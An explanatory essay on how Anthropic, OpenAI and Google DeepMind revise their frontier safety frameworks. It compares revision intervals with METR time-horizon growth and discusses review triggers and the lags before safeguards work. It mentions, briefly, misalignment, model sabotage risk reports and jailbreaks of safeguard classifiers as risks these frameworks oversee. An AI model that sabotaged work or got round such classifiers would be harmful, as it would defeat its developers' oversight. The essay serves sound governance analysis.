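# How companies keep voluntary AI risk practices up to date, and whether the updates keep pace with AI capabilities

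## What voluntary AI risk practices are and why they are written to be revised

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI company sets out how it will look for severe risks in its most capable models and what it will do when it finds them. These risks are help with biological or chemical weapons, serious cyberattacks, AI systems that act against their developers' intentions, and AI research that runs faster than people can oversee it. Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, has a Frontier Safety Framework.

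These documents are voluntary in that each company writes its own and can rewrite it. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require frameworks from large developers, but the developers still define most of the thresholds. Anthropic and OpenAI address those legal duties in separate documents (OpenAI's is the *Frontier Governance Framework*) and keep their voluntary ones as well.

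METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of frontier AI safety policies in 2023. Anthropic published the first one that September, followed by OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That same month, sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to write one, and four more joined them later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025) compares nine elements of the twelve companies' policies published by December 2025. All twelve companies say they will update their policies, but only nine describe capability thresholds and only seven commit to bringing out a model's full abilities in testing.

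### What a framework contains

A framework first names a risk, such as biological weapons, which all three companies cover. It then describes a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the company commits to stronger protection. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), one threshold is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic calls this an if-then commitment, meaning that if a model has the ability, the safeguards must be in place.

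The company runs tests to find out whether a model has the ability. Some are sets of questions that a computer can mark in hours, while others are studies with human participants in a working laboratory, which take months. The safeguards against this threat include classifiers, separate programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic also controls who may bypass the classifiers and pays outsiders who find jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do what its developer has tried to prevent. Other measures protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft.

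At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether all this is enough. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders makes a recommendation and the company's leadership decides, according to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

The three companies fill in this common outline differently. In the table, "misalignment" means an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. A "safety case" is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

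| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025, extended April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | Chemical and biological weapons; misalignment in high-stakes settings; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research; misalignment |
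| Thresholds | A description in words for each risk, with two for weapons | "High" and "Critical" | Critical Capability Levels, with lower Tracked Capability Levels in some areas |
| Response at a threshold | Planned safeguards, and a public report on the risk that remains | At High, safeguards before release; at Critical, during development as well | Review of a safety case before launch; for advanced AI-research levels, before large-scale internal use too |

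### Four layers that age at different speeds

The text of a framework's rules, its thresholds, its tests and its safeguards can go out of date separately, so finding out whether the framework is current involves checking all four.

Tests go out of date faster than the other parts of a framework. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its policy that February, it reported that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly. The company could no longer use those tests to argue that the risk was low, but they were too shallow to prove that it was high. Testers call such a test saturated. Anthropic had also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such studies end. A new model can saturate a test as soon as its training finishes, even if the framework has not changed.

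Safeguards become less effective as attackers learn to get round them, and companies can replace them without revising their policies. Anthropic promises in its policy to keep protections at least as strong as the present ones but leaves the specifics open. In February 2026, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set a goal of finding jailbreaks in its biological and chemical weapons classifiers at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward programme combined. It had "moderate confidence" of achieving this by January 2027. It finished this work on October 6, 2026, after comparing an automated system with reward programmes it had run between April and September. Anthropic did not then issue a new version of the policy, and its policy page, last updated on December 2, still lists the July version as the newest (Anthropic, 2026).

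Thresholds describe abilities, so a better model does not in itself make them wrong. But what it takes to reach a threshold can change if the point of comparison moves. If a company compared the help a new model gives an amateur with the help available from tools already on the market, each generation would look like a small step, and no model might ever reach the threshold. All three companies guard against this by using a fixed baseline. OpenAI, in the passages that METR collected, measures a model's help to novices against the tools of 2021. Google DeepMind uses a baseline without generative AI. For its threshold on novel weapons, Anthropic asks what a team would need in a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

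Even a well-founded threshold can need revising when a company's understanding of the threat changes. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), one of a series assessing the overall risk from the company's models, lists two thresholds that Anthropic had updated since the previous report, one for automated AI research and one for novel weapons.

How fast a threshold ages also depends on how the company has expressed it. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, uses a score on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems. Once a model scores above 50%, Magic must add a full set of dangerous-capability tests to its policy before substantial further development or public release. A numerical threshold leaves little doubt about whether a model has crossed it, but it becomes outdated when the benchmark does. Anthropic's verbal descriptions should last longer, but they are less clear. The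 company found its preset levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated".

The written policy is usually slower to change than the tests and safeguards it describes, because revisions need formal approval, which at Anthropic comes from the board of directors. A recent revision date shows that the text was updated, but it reveals little about the tests or safeguards. The tests may have stopped working months earlier, or the safeguards may already go well beyond what the text requires.

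### The reasons companies give for constant revision

All three companies say their rules will change. "We have always intended for our RSP to be a living document," Anthropic writes of its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI used the phrase "living document" in 2023 and 2025. Google DeepMind's *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) says that the framework "will continue evolving". The companies' reasons differ, and some justify more revision than others.

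The simplest reason to revise a framework is that companies cannot foresee every risk it will have to cover. Anthropic describes its policy as an attempt to address risks "not present at the time the policy is written". When it wrote the first version, in September 2023, language models were essentially chat interfaces. By February 2026 they browsed the web, wrote and ran code, operated computers and carried out long series of actions on their own, and each new ability had brought new risks. In the first edition of its framework, OpenAI (2023) called its list of risk categories "almost certainly not exhaustive" and set up a process to search for unknown ones.

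That list did change, but not in the same direction at every company. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework and left it to other policies, such as its limits on political campaigning. Five months later Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation, which covers models that people could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. The two categories overlap a good deal, though they are not identical. Companies evidently have plenty of discretion over how to revise their rules as they learn more about a risk.

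Voluntary practices are also written to be revised because the methods for testing models are still immature. In 2023 OpenAI described the study of catastrophic AI risk as "nascent" and its own thresholds as "speculative". More than two years later Anthropic wrote that the science of model evaluation "isn't well-developed enough to provide dispositive answers". This is probably the best-supported of the reasons, given the saturated biology tests and the inconclusive laboratory trial. But a company that cannot tell whether a model has passed a threshold will also have trouble showing that a change to the threshold was right.

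Testing models often enough has also become difficult. OpenAI said in 2025 that it could improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. It responded with automated tests that could keep up, and still used slower expert studies to check that the automated tests measured the right things.

Companies also learn by using the rules. Flynn and colleagues say "lessons from implementation" will help shape future versions. By early 2026, Anthropic had found that its policy pushed it to build better classifiers, and that the stronger safeguards it switched on in May 2025 were feasible at reasonable cost. But the hope that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act had largely failed. Companies write newer documents expecting to revise them as they learn. In September 2026 OpenAI published early guidelines for safety cases on training runs, *Towards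 safety cases for frontier AI training*, and wrote that they "reflect our current learnings" and would evolve.

The remaining reason for keeping these practices open to revision is what competitors might do. Anthropic expects to revise its policy as it gains experience in a field where the risks to society "depend on the actions of many developers". It argues that if one careful company stopped while the others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. It therefore separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it "may adjust our requirements" if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risk landscape had really changed, publicly acknowledge the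 adjustment, make sure the overall risk of severe harm did not meaningfully rise, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Flynn and colleagues describe no such clause in their announcement.

What companies learn about risks, tests and safeguards can lead them to tighten or loosen their rules, and so far it has often added to them. A company may also loosen its rules because of what a rival does. That may be a good reason if the alternative really is that only careless developers remain at the frontier, but it has no bearing on whether the old rule was correct. When a company calls its rules a "living document", readers need to know which of these reasons led to a particular change.

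### Older ideas about control and speed

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying difficulty, which is older than AI, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can change a young technology cheaply, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Later writers named this the Collingridge dilemma. One of his examples was an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the gravest problem was the dust cars raised from untarred roads. Collingridge put little faith in better forecasting and instead recommended decisions whose errors people can discover quickly and correct at low cost.

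A framework written to be revised is a decision of that type. In its original policy, Anthropic went further and tried to avoid both sides of the dilemma. It committed early, when doing so was easy, to strengthening safeguards as its models became more capable, and it left the safeguards for the most advanced levels largely undefined until more was known. As its models approached those levels, Anthropic concluded that a company acting alone might be unable to provide some of the protections it had sketched, and it restructured the policy in 2026.

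Collingridge was thinking of societies that try to control a technology from outside. A company that writes rules for its own models has an advantage over them, because it sees each model before anyone else and can hold it back. But it is also at a disadvantage, because it learns about the model just when the model is nearly ready to sell.

Writers on technology law have a related idea, the pacing problem, which is that technology changes faster than the law that governs it. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, developed the idea with Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011). Marchant gives two causes: many laws assume that technology stands still, and legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower to adjust. Because the problem is one of speed, it would remain even if everyone knew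 what the law ought to be. Collingridge's dilemma is instead a problem of ignorance, which would trouble even a regulator that could act overnight.

Marchant and others have looked to soft law for part of the remedy. They use the term for standards, codes of conduct and company commitments that governments do not directly enforce and that the organizations behind them can change without waiting for a legislature. Frontier safety frameworks are a form of soft law. Their main appeal is speed, so it is a weakness if a company takes longer to gather its own evidence than to build a new model. Anthropic's laboratory trial suggests that the pacing problem can also occur within a single company.

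International bodies use the term "agile governance" for rule-making that allows for constant change. In a 2018 white paper, the World Economic Forum defined it as policy-making that is adaptive, human-centred, inclusive and sustainable, and that no longer belongs to governments alone. In its 2021 recommendation on agile regulatory governance, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, asked governments to keep evaluating rules throughout their life, involve the people affected, set goals where they can instead of prescribing methods, and cooperate across agencies and borders.

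Under ordinary periodic review, an institution rereads its rules on a fixed date. Agile governance also allows new evidence to prompt a revision between dates. For example, under Google DeepMind's update clause, as METR quotes it, the company will update its framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework is no longer adequate or that the company is not following it properly. Agile governance also involves outsiders in the revision and favours rules about results, so that methods can change while the rule stays the same. Anthropic's policy now takes this approach in its recommendation for the whole industry, which is that each developer make a strong argument that its systems will not cause catastrophe. The policy leaves the method open, and the company concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good argument.

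Anthropic describes the risk governance it wants as "proportional, iterative, and exportable". OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recommends that governments develop policy "openly and repeatedly", with stronger rules as capabilities grow. The World Economic Forum's definition and the OECD's recommendation do not require rules to get stronger as capabilities grow, so a company could satisfy both with a rule that it loosens every six months in response to new evidence.

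Companies can revise their rules often without revising them well, and rules can fall out of date even when companies promise to keep them current. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that, by the company's account, most of the document dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI had also rewritten the framework in 2025. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found that version's structure more sensible than the old one, but objected that the text "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI generally did not state how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked.

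Companies would be under less pressure to revise their rules if new models came more slowly. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing that developers now need to "slow down enough to navigate it safely" (Amodei, 2026). On November 30, Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. When new models keep coming, each revision may keep the rules suited to them, arrive too late, or weaken the rules, and people outside the company need a way to tell which has happened.

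## Comparing the update interval with the pace of capability change

An outsider can estimate how much AI models improved while a company's rules stayed the same. If a measure of ability doubles every *d* months and the company revises its rules after *T* months, the measure grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) between revisions.

The usual measure of capability is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. It was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks with checkable answers. At that pace, the horizon grows about 1.8-fold between quarterly reviews, 3.2-fold between half-yearly reviews,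 10-fold between yearly reviews and 100-fold between two-yearly reviews. Doubling the interval squares the growth factor, so moving from yearly to two-yearly reviews adds far more growth between reviews than moving from quarterly to half-yearly ones.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates as it tests new models, explains the method. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI model then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time people needed, which one can write as

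p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where *t* is the human time, *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

A 27-hour horizon means that a model is predicted to succeed about half the time on METR's tasks that take a person 27 hours. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The success rate does not apply to all work that takes a person 27 hours, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and the human times are those of someone new to the project, such as a freelance contractor.

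METR also changed its set of tasks in January 2026. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the set grew from 170 tasks to 228, and that the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. The new set changed the results for old models. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. The doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. By May, METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with this set. The November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

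The one-hour figure from March 2025 and the 27-hour figure from November 2026 therefore come from different tests. Compared directly, they imply a doubling every 4.2 months, or sevenfold growth in a year, while METR's estimate of 3.6 months implies tenfold growth. METR's estimate is better because a trend through many models depends less on any one of them, but it is still approximate.

The growth rate seems more reliable than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10%. A 10% error in the doubling time would put a year's growth between 8-fold and 13-fold. But this check kept METR's tasks, and the January change of tasks had moved the doubling time by about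 a fifth.

### The three companies' revision dates

The table gives the time between dated versions of each framework and the growth in time horizon that the formula implies. One column uses the 131-day doubling time that METR measured from 2023 onwards, which suits the earlier intervals better. The other uses the doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days) from November 2026.

| Company | Version dated | Next version | Days | Growth at 131 days | Growth at 3.6 months |
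|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 19, 2023 | October 15, 2024 | 392 | 8.0 | 12 |
| | October 15, 2024 | March 31, 2025 | 167 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| | March 31, 2025 | May 14, 2025 | 44 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| | May 14, 2025 | February 24, 2026 | 286 | 4.5 | 6.1 |
| | February 24, 2026 | April 2, 2026 | 37 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| | April 2, 2026 | April 29, 2026 | 27 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| | April 29, 2026 | May 26, 2026 | 27 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
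| | May 26, 2026 | July 8, 2026 | 43 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| | July 8, 2026 | None by December 2, 2026 | 147 so far | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| OpenAI | December 18, 2023 | April 15, 2025 | 484 | 13 | 21 |
| | April 15, 2025 | Rewrite announced August 18, 2026 | 490 | 13 | 22 |
| Google DeepMind | September 22, 2025 | April 17, 2026 | 207 | 3.0 | 3.7 |

Google DeepMind published the first version of its safety framework in May 2024 and the third in September 2025, an average of about eight months between versions. Its update clause allows a full year, in which capability would grow tenfold at the current pace.

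METR's measurements of OpenAI's models provide a check on the formula for the company's first update interval. METR has measured the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in November 2023, a month before its first framework, and o3, which came out the day after the second. The horizon rose from 3.6 minutes to 121 on the January 2026 task set, a 34-fold increase, and from 8.5 minutes to 94 on the older set, an 11-fold increase. The formula gives an increase of 13-fold to 21-fold, which lies between the two measured results. OpenAI's models changed a great deal under a single edition of the rules on both task sets, but the size of the increase depends heavily on which tasks METR used.

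Anthropic's record is harder to summarise because its update intervals vary widely. The eight completed intervals average 128 days, not much longer than one doubling, and their median is under 44 days. Both figures make the updates look more timely than they were, because they give a 27-day interval as much weight as a 392-day one. Three long intervals make up 845 of the 1,023 days between the first version and the July 2026 one. On a randomly chosen day in that period, the current interval would be 264 days long on average, about twice the simple average, and the rules in force would be about 132 days old.

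Some of the short intervals also ended in very small changes. Anthropic revised a footnote in May 2025 and wrote that its two clarifications in April 2026 did not significantly change the policy's substance. New versions carry over old text, too. Constantin reported that most of OpenAI's framework was material from December 2023. That material was 974 days old when OpenAI announced its rewrite, twice the age suggested by the framework's version date.

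### Recognition, decision and implementation lag

The gap between versions is also only part of the delay between a new ability and a response to it. Economists divide governments' delays in responding to recessions into three lags, and the same terms work for AI companies. Recognition lag is the time between an ability appearing in a model and the company finding out. Decision lag runs from then until someone with authority decides what to do. Implementation lag runs from the decision until the new safeguard or rule is working.

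METR needs at least one to two weeks just to measure a model's time horizon, because it has to set up access, find the software tools that bring out the model's best performance, repeat failed runs and check by hand for cheating. Anthropic initially planned to test its models every three months. In 2024 it finished one round three days late and then extended the interval to six months, so that its staff would not have to rush to draw out a model's full abilities. At the seven-month doubling time that METR later calculated for 2019 to 2025, this change raised the growth in time horizon between tests from 1.3-fold to 1.8-fold. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, it would raise that growth from 1.8-fold to 3.2-fold. Anthropic had a real reason to extend the interval, since a hurried test can miss an ability altogether, but models now improve more in six months than they did when it made the change.

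Implementation can take longer than testing. Anthropic's work on finding jailbreaks in its weapons classifiers took more than seven months, or about two capability doublings at the current pace.

Suppose a company reviews its framework every six months, and one of its models gains a dangerous ability a month after a review. The company's tests take a month to reveal the ability (the recognition lag). The responsible committee then waits four months for the next scheduled review and takes two more weeks to decide (a decision lag of 4.5 months). Engineers need another 2.5 months to build the safeguard (the implementation lag). The three lags total 8 months. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon grows 4.7-fold over that period. If the best models could do eight-hour tasks when the ability appeared, they can do 37-hour tasks by the time the safeguard works.

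If the same company moves to quarterly reviews, the committee waits only one month, the total falls to 5 months and the horizon reaches 21 hours. If a test result instead calls the committee together at once, the total is 4 months and the horizon reaches 17 hours. Even if the committee decided instantly, testing and building would still take 3.5 months, in which the horizon roughly doubles. Past a certain point, this company would gain more from testing faster and building safeguards in advance than from reviewing more often.

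The harm a lag can do depends on who can use the model in the meantime. If the company withholds the model from customers until the safeguard works, the eight-month lag mostly costs it sales, though its staff may still be using the model and someone could steal it. If the model is already on sale, customers have access to the dangerous capability throughout the lag.

### Where the comparison can mislead

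A tenfold increase in time horizon does not mean a tenfold increase in risk, or even a fixed increase in task difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Much of the 34-fold growth in the time horizon of OpenAI's models between its first two frameworks fell within this 2-to-30-minute range.

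METR's time horizon also fits some risks better than others. Its tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, so it bears most directly on cyberattacks and automated AI research and is much weaker evidence about biological weapons. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use and found similar exponential trends, though at very different absolute levels. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and cautioned that other abilities may not have sped up as much. Newsroom America reported that models in METR's November tests also had to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

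*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data from OpenAI and Google on their internal work. For the same models, at an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) likewise found that none of six leading models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on tasks from Epoch AI's own work.

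A constant gap between benchmarks and real work, however large, would not change the growth factor, which depends only on the doubling time. More important here, Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, the table overstates how quickly models become more useful for ordinary work. The table may still be a fair guide to some kinds of misuse, because an attacker who can try repeatedly and see what works does not need a model that succeeds 80% of the time.

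Other evidence points to faster growth. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR assessment of Anthropic, which found that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. That assessment used a broader index of abilities, and the 3.6-month figure may already include some of the speed-up. But the formula assumes a constant doubling time. If the doubling time fell to 1.8 months, the 100-fold growth that now takes two years would happen between yearly reviews.

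A long interval is also less worrying if the rule describes an ability in general terms and the company keeps replacing the tests behind it. Rules that name particular tests can make replacing them harder. In 2024, Anthropic replaced some placeholder tasks with what it considered a stronger test of autonomy, and then found that its policy could be read as requiring a formal amendment first. The tests were meant to represent tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Going from two hours to eight takes only two doublings, so at the current pace the time horizon crosses that range in about seven months.

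Frequent revision does not guarantee that the rules are ready when a model crosses a threshold. The time horizon is an average over many tasks, and a model's success on any one of them can change abruptly. GPT-5, whose horizon METR then put at about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours and always failed on another third. Models could go from always failing a dangerous task to always succeeding at it in a single release. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to meet the company's Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI applied a version of its framework that was 504 days old, but a version from the month before would not have made the crossing any less sudden.

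### What to measure instead of counting versions

A company can learn more by recording four dates for each threshold that a model approaches or crosses: when the model with the ability first existed, when tests revealed the ability, when the company decided what to do, and when the safeguard was working. The intervals between consecutive dates are the three lags. The first date is often uncertain because nobody tests a model continuously during training, so the company may have to use the date of the last test that did not find the ability. It should report the average lag, the longest lag, and who had access to the model during the longest one.

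The age of a company's tests also matters, so for each risk the company can state when it last ran a test hard enough to detect a threshold crossing and how much its best model has improved since. A saturated test should not count, however recently the company ran it. Within about three months of its release, even METR's task set had stopped giving reliable figures for time horizons above 16 hours.

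The most useful figure would be the warning time before a threshold. If a measured ability still has to grow by a factor of *M* to reach the threshold, the company has about d × log2(M) months left. A fourfold margin at the current doubling time gives 7.2 months. The invented company above, with its total lag of 8 months, would be too late if it started then, and would have to start while its models were still a factor of 4.7 below the threshold.

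This margin is hard to measure in practice. Anthropic's first policy included a sixfold "scaling buffer", meant to keep models from growing past a threshold between tests. In 2024 Anthropic reported that its tests in one area were not designed to establish the buffer, and that it could not predict the buffer with confidence using its techniques. It relied instead on observation and rough predictions, and considered the risk minimal because abilities were then improving fairly smoothly as models grew. A company that cannot measure the margin precisely can still give it as a range and plan from the low end.

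## Choosing what triggers a review

A review trigger is the date, event or measured change that requires a company to review a model or its own rules. Every kind of trigger has a weakness. Fixed dates don't adjust to how fast models improve, a review triggered by a release may come weeks after staff have started using the model, and a review triggered by an incident comes after something has already gone wrong. Companies therefore tend to use several triggers. In March 2025, all twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* except Meta, Cohere and Nvidia had written down when or how often they would test their models.

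### A fixed date

A date is the easiest trigger for outsiders to check, because anyone can see whether a report came out on time. The company also cannot argue that too little has changed to justify a review. Scheduled reviews also catch improvements that arrive in small steps, such as better prompts or software that lets a model use tools. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic called for full tests after six months' worth of such improvements. It used calendar time because it had no way to measure their effect more precisely.

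However, a deadline can make the tests worse. Anthropic gave this as its reason for moving from three-month to six-month testing in October 2024, after the three-day delay mentioned earlier. When it disclosed the delay, Anthropic said its teams had used the extra days to improve elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's best performance. It wrote that the three-month cycle had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods.

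Some evidence supports this explanation. In the same review, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Leaving these out can make a model look less capable than it is, and repeating the same test every quarter does not correct the error.

The objection is that Anthropic doubled the interval because of a three-day delay, at a time when AI progress was not slowing down. The company still required full tests after a large enough jump in a model's performance, or if the Responsible Scaling Officer decided they were needed. The change mainly let improvements made after a model's main training run build up for longer without being tested. Six months later, OpenAI reported that it could sometimes improve its models without a major new training run, which is the kind of progress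 covered by the trigger Anthropic had relaxed.

Anthropic could have met both concerns by running quick automated tests every month and thorough ones every six months. Its 2024 policy included a short preliminary assessment to decide whether a model needed the full round of tests, but the company promised only to run it "routinely".

Since February 2026, Anthropic's main deadline has been to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Since July, each report has had to describe the company's models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. Anthropic said this 30-day allowance would spare its staff from having to add very recent developments at short notice, much the same argument as in 2024. If the company takes the full six months, the newest report can be seven months out of date by the time the next one appears. At the current doubling time, the time horizon grows almost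 fourfold in seven months.

Companies also schedule reviews of the rules themselves. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a yearly review of whether the framework still suits the risks and whether the company has been following it.

OpenAI has a more detailed procedure for its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the document that covers its legal duties. The company assesses the framework at least every 12 months. Its legal department also considers changes in the law, model capabilities and available safeguards, as well as incidents elsewhere in the industry. The Safety Advisory Group, the heads of safety systems and preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and senior executives may propose changes. The legal department decides which updates are necessary, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board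 and the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversee the important ones. OpenAI then publishes the changes and its reasons within 30 days.

Many people can therefore start a revision at OpenAI. But the procedure does not specify how much capabilities must change before someone has to start one, so its only firm trigger is the 12-month date.

### A new model or release

A release is a natural time for a review because it gives customers, including malicious ones, access to the model. Google DeepMind runs a full assessment of dangerous capabilities before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. It may skip the assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers.

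Releases have become so frequent that a full review of each one is hard to sustain, so OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* relies more on automated tests. The alternative is to review only the releases that matter, but someone has to decide which ones do. Google DeepMind requires a new full assessment for a later version of a model only if that version is meaningfully more capable and the company believes the increase could undermine its earlier case that the risk was acceptable.

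Anthropic applies a similar filter to off-cycle updates, the risk analyses it publishes between Risk Reports. It must publish one when it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. The analysis can cover chemical and biological weapons, misalignment or automated research.

If a filter like this compares each version with the one before, ten small improvements may never trigger a review, even though they add up to a large improvement. Google DeepMind avoids this by comparing each version with the last one that went through a full assessment. Anthropic's baseline for comparison includes models that it analysed only in a system card, the document it publishes with a new model, so the baseline can rise with every release. The harm is limited because each of those models has had some public analysis, but Anthropic says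 it holds its Risk Reports to a higher standard than its system cards.

### Growth in computing power or ability

The early frameworks had numerical triggers based on "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method. A model with four times the effective compute of an older model performs about as well as the older model would have with four times the training compute.

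In September 2023, Anthropic set its trigger at a fourfold increase in effective compute. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) called for tests at every increase of more than twofold and after any major algorithmic breakthrough. The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, used a sixfold increase. The last column of the table shows how many times each trigger would fire while effective compute grew a hundredfold.

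| Company | Compute trigger | Time limit for later improvements | Rounds of tests per 100-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4 times | 3 months | 3 |
| OpenAI, 2023 | More than 2 times | None stated | 6 |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6 times | 3 months | 2 |

A compute trigger can prompt a review while a model is still in training, long before anyone uses it. OpenAI planned to test before, during and after training for this reason. A binding compute threshold also leaves the company less room to argue about whether a review is due. The critique *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious* pointed out that Google DeepMind had said only that it aimed to follow its testing intervals.

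Effective compute is an estimate, and it is a poor guide to any particular danger. A fourfold increase might make a model much better at hacking but barely better at biology. In 2024 Anthropic called measuring effective compute an open research question and said it might replace the metric. The current Anthropic and Google DeepMind frameworks contain no compute multiple. Both companies now judge whether a model is meaningfully more capable, which is closer to what matters but much harder for an outsider to check.

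A company can also use one of its own models as the baseline for triggering a review. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised that for every later frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, it would publish a report on the risk of sabotage by the model itself. It published one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Anthropic had concluded that Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for automated AI research, but said that this was becoming harder and more subjective to establish with confidence. Because the trigger was a comparison with Opus 4.5, Anthropic did not have to settle whether Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold before a report was required.

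### Early warnings below the threshold

A company that waits for a model to reach a threshold before acting has no time left to prepare. Google DeepMind therefore sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its Critical Capability Levels. An alert means a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. The company then works out how close the model is and prepares a response, usually by strengthening safeguards.

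The distance between the alert and the critical level has to match the testing interval. In 2024, Google DeepMind wanted its alerts to go off while a model still needed at least a sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, to reach the critical level. Its testing intervals were the same, so a model that fell just short of triggering an alert in one round should not have been able to reach the critical level before the next. But the margin did not include time to build safeguards. If safeguards were not ready, Google DeepMind said it would pause development or deployment, or add protocols such as more precise tests.

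The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, recorded that Gemini 2.5 Pro set off Google DeepMind's alert for help with cyberattacks, although it had not reached the critical level. Google DeepMind responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards. According to ConductAtlas' *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure*, an entry on a website that tracks companies' terms, the later Gemini 3.1 Pro also reached the cyber alert threshold. An alert that goes off for one generation after another eventually gives the company no new information, and the company then needs a finer measure of how close its models are to the critical level.

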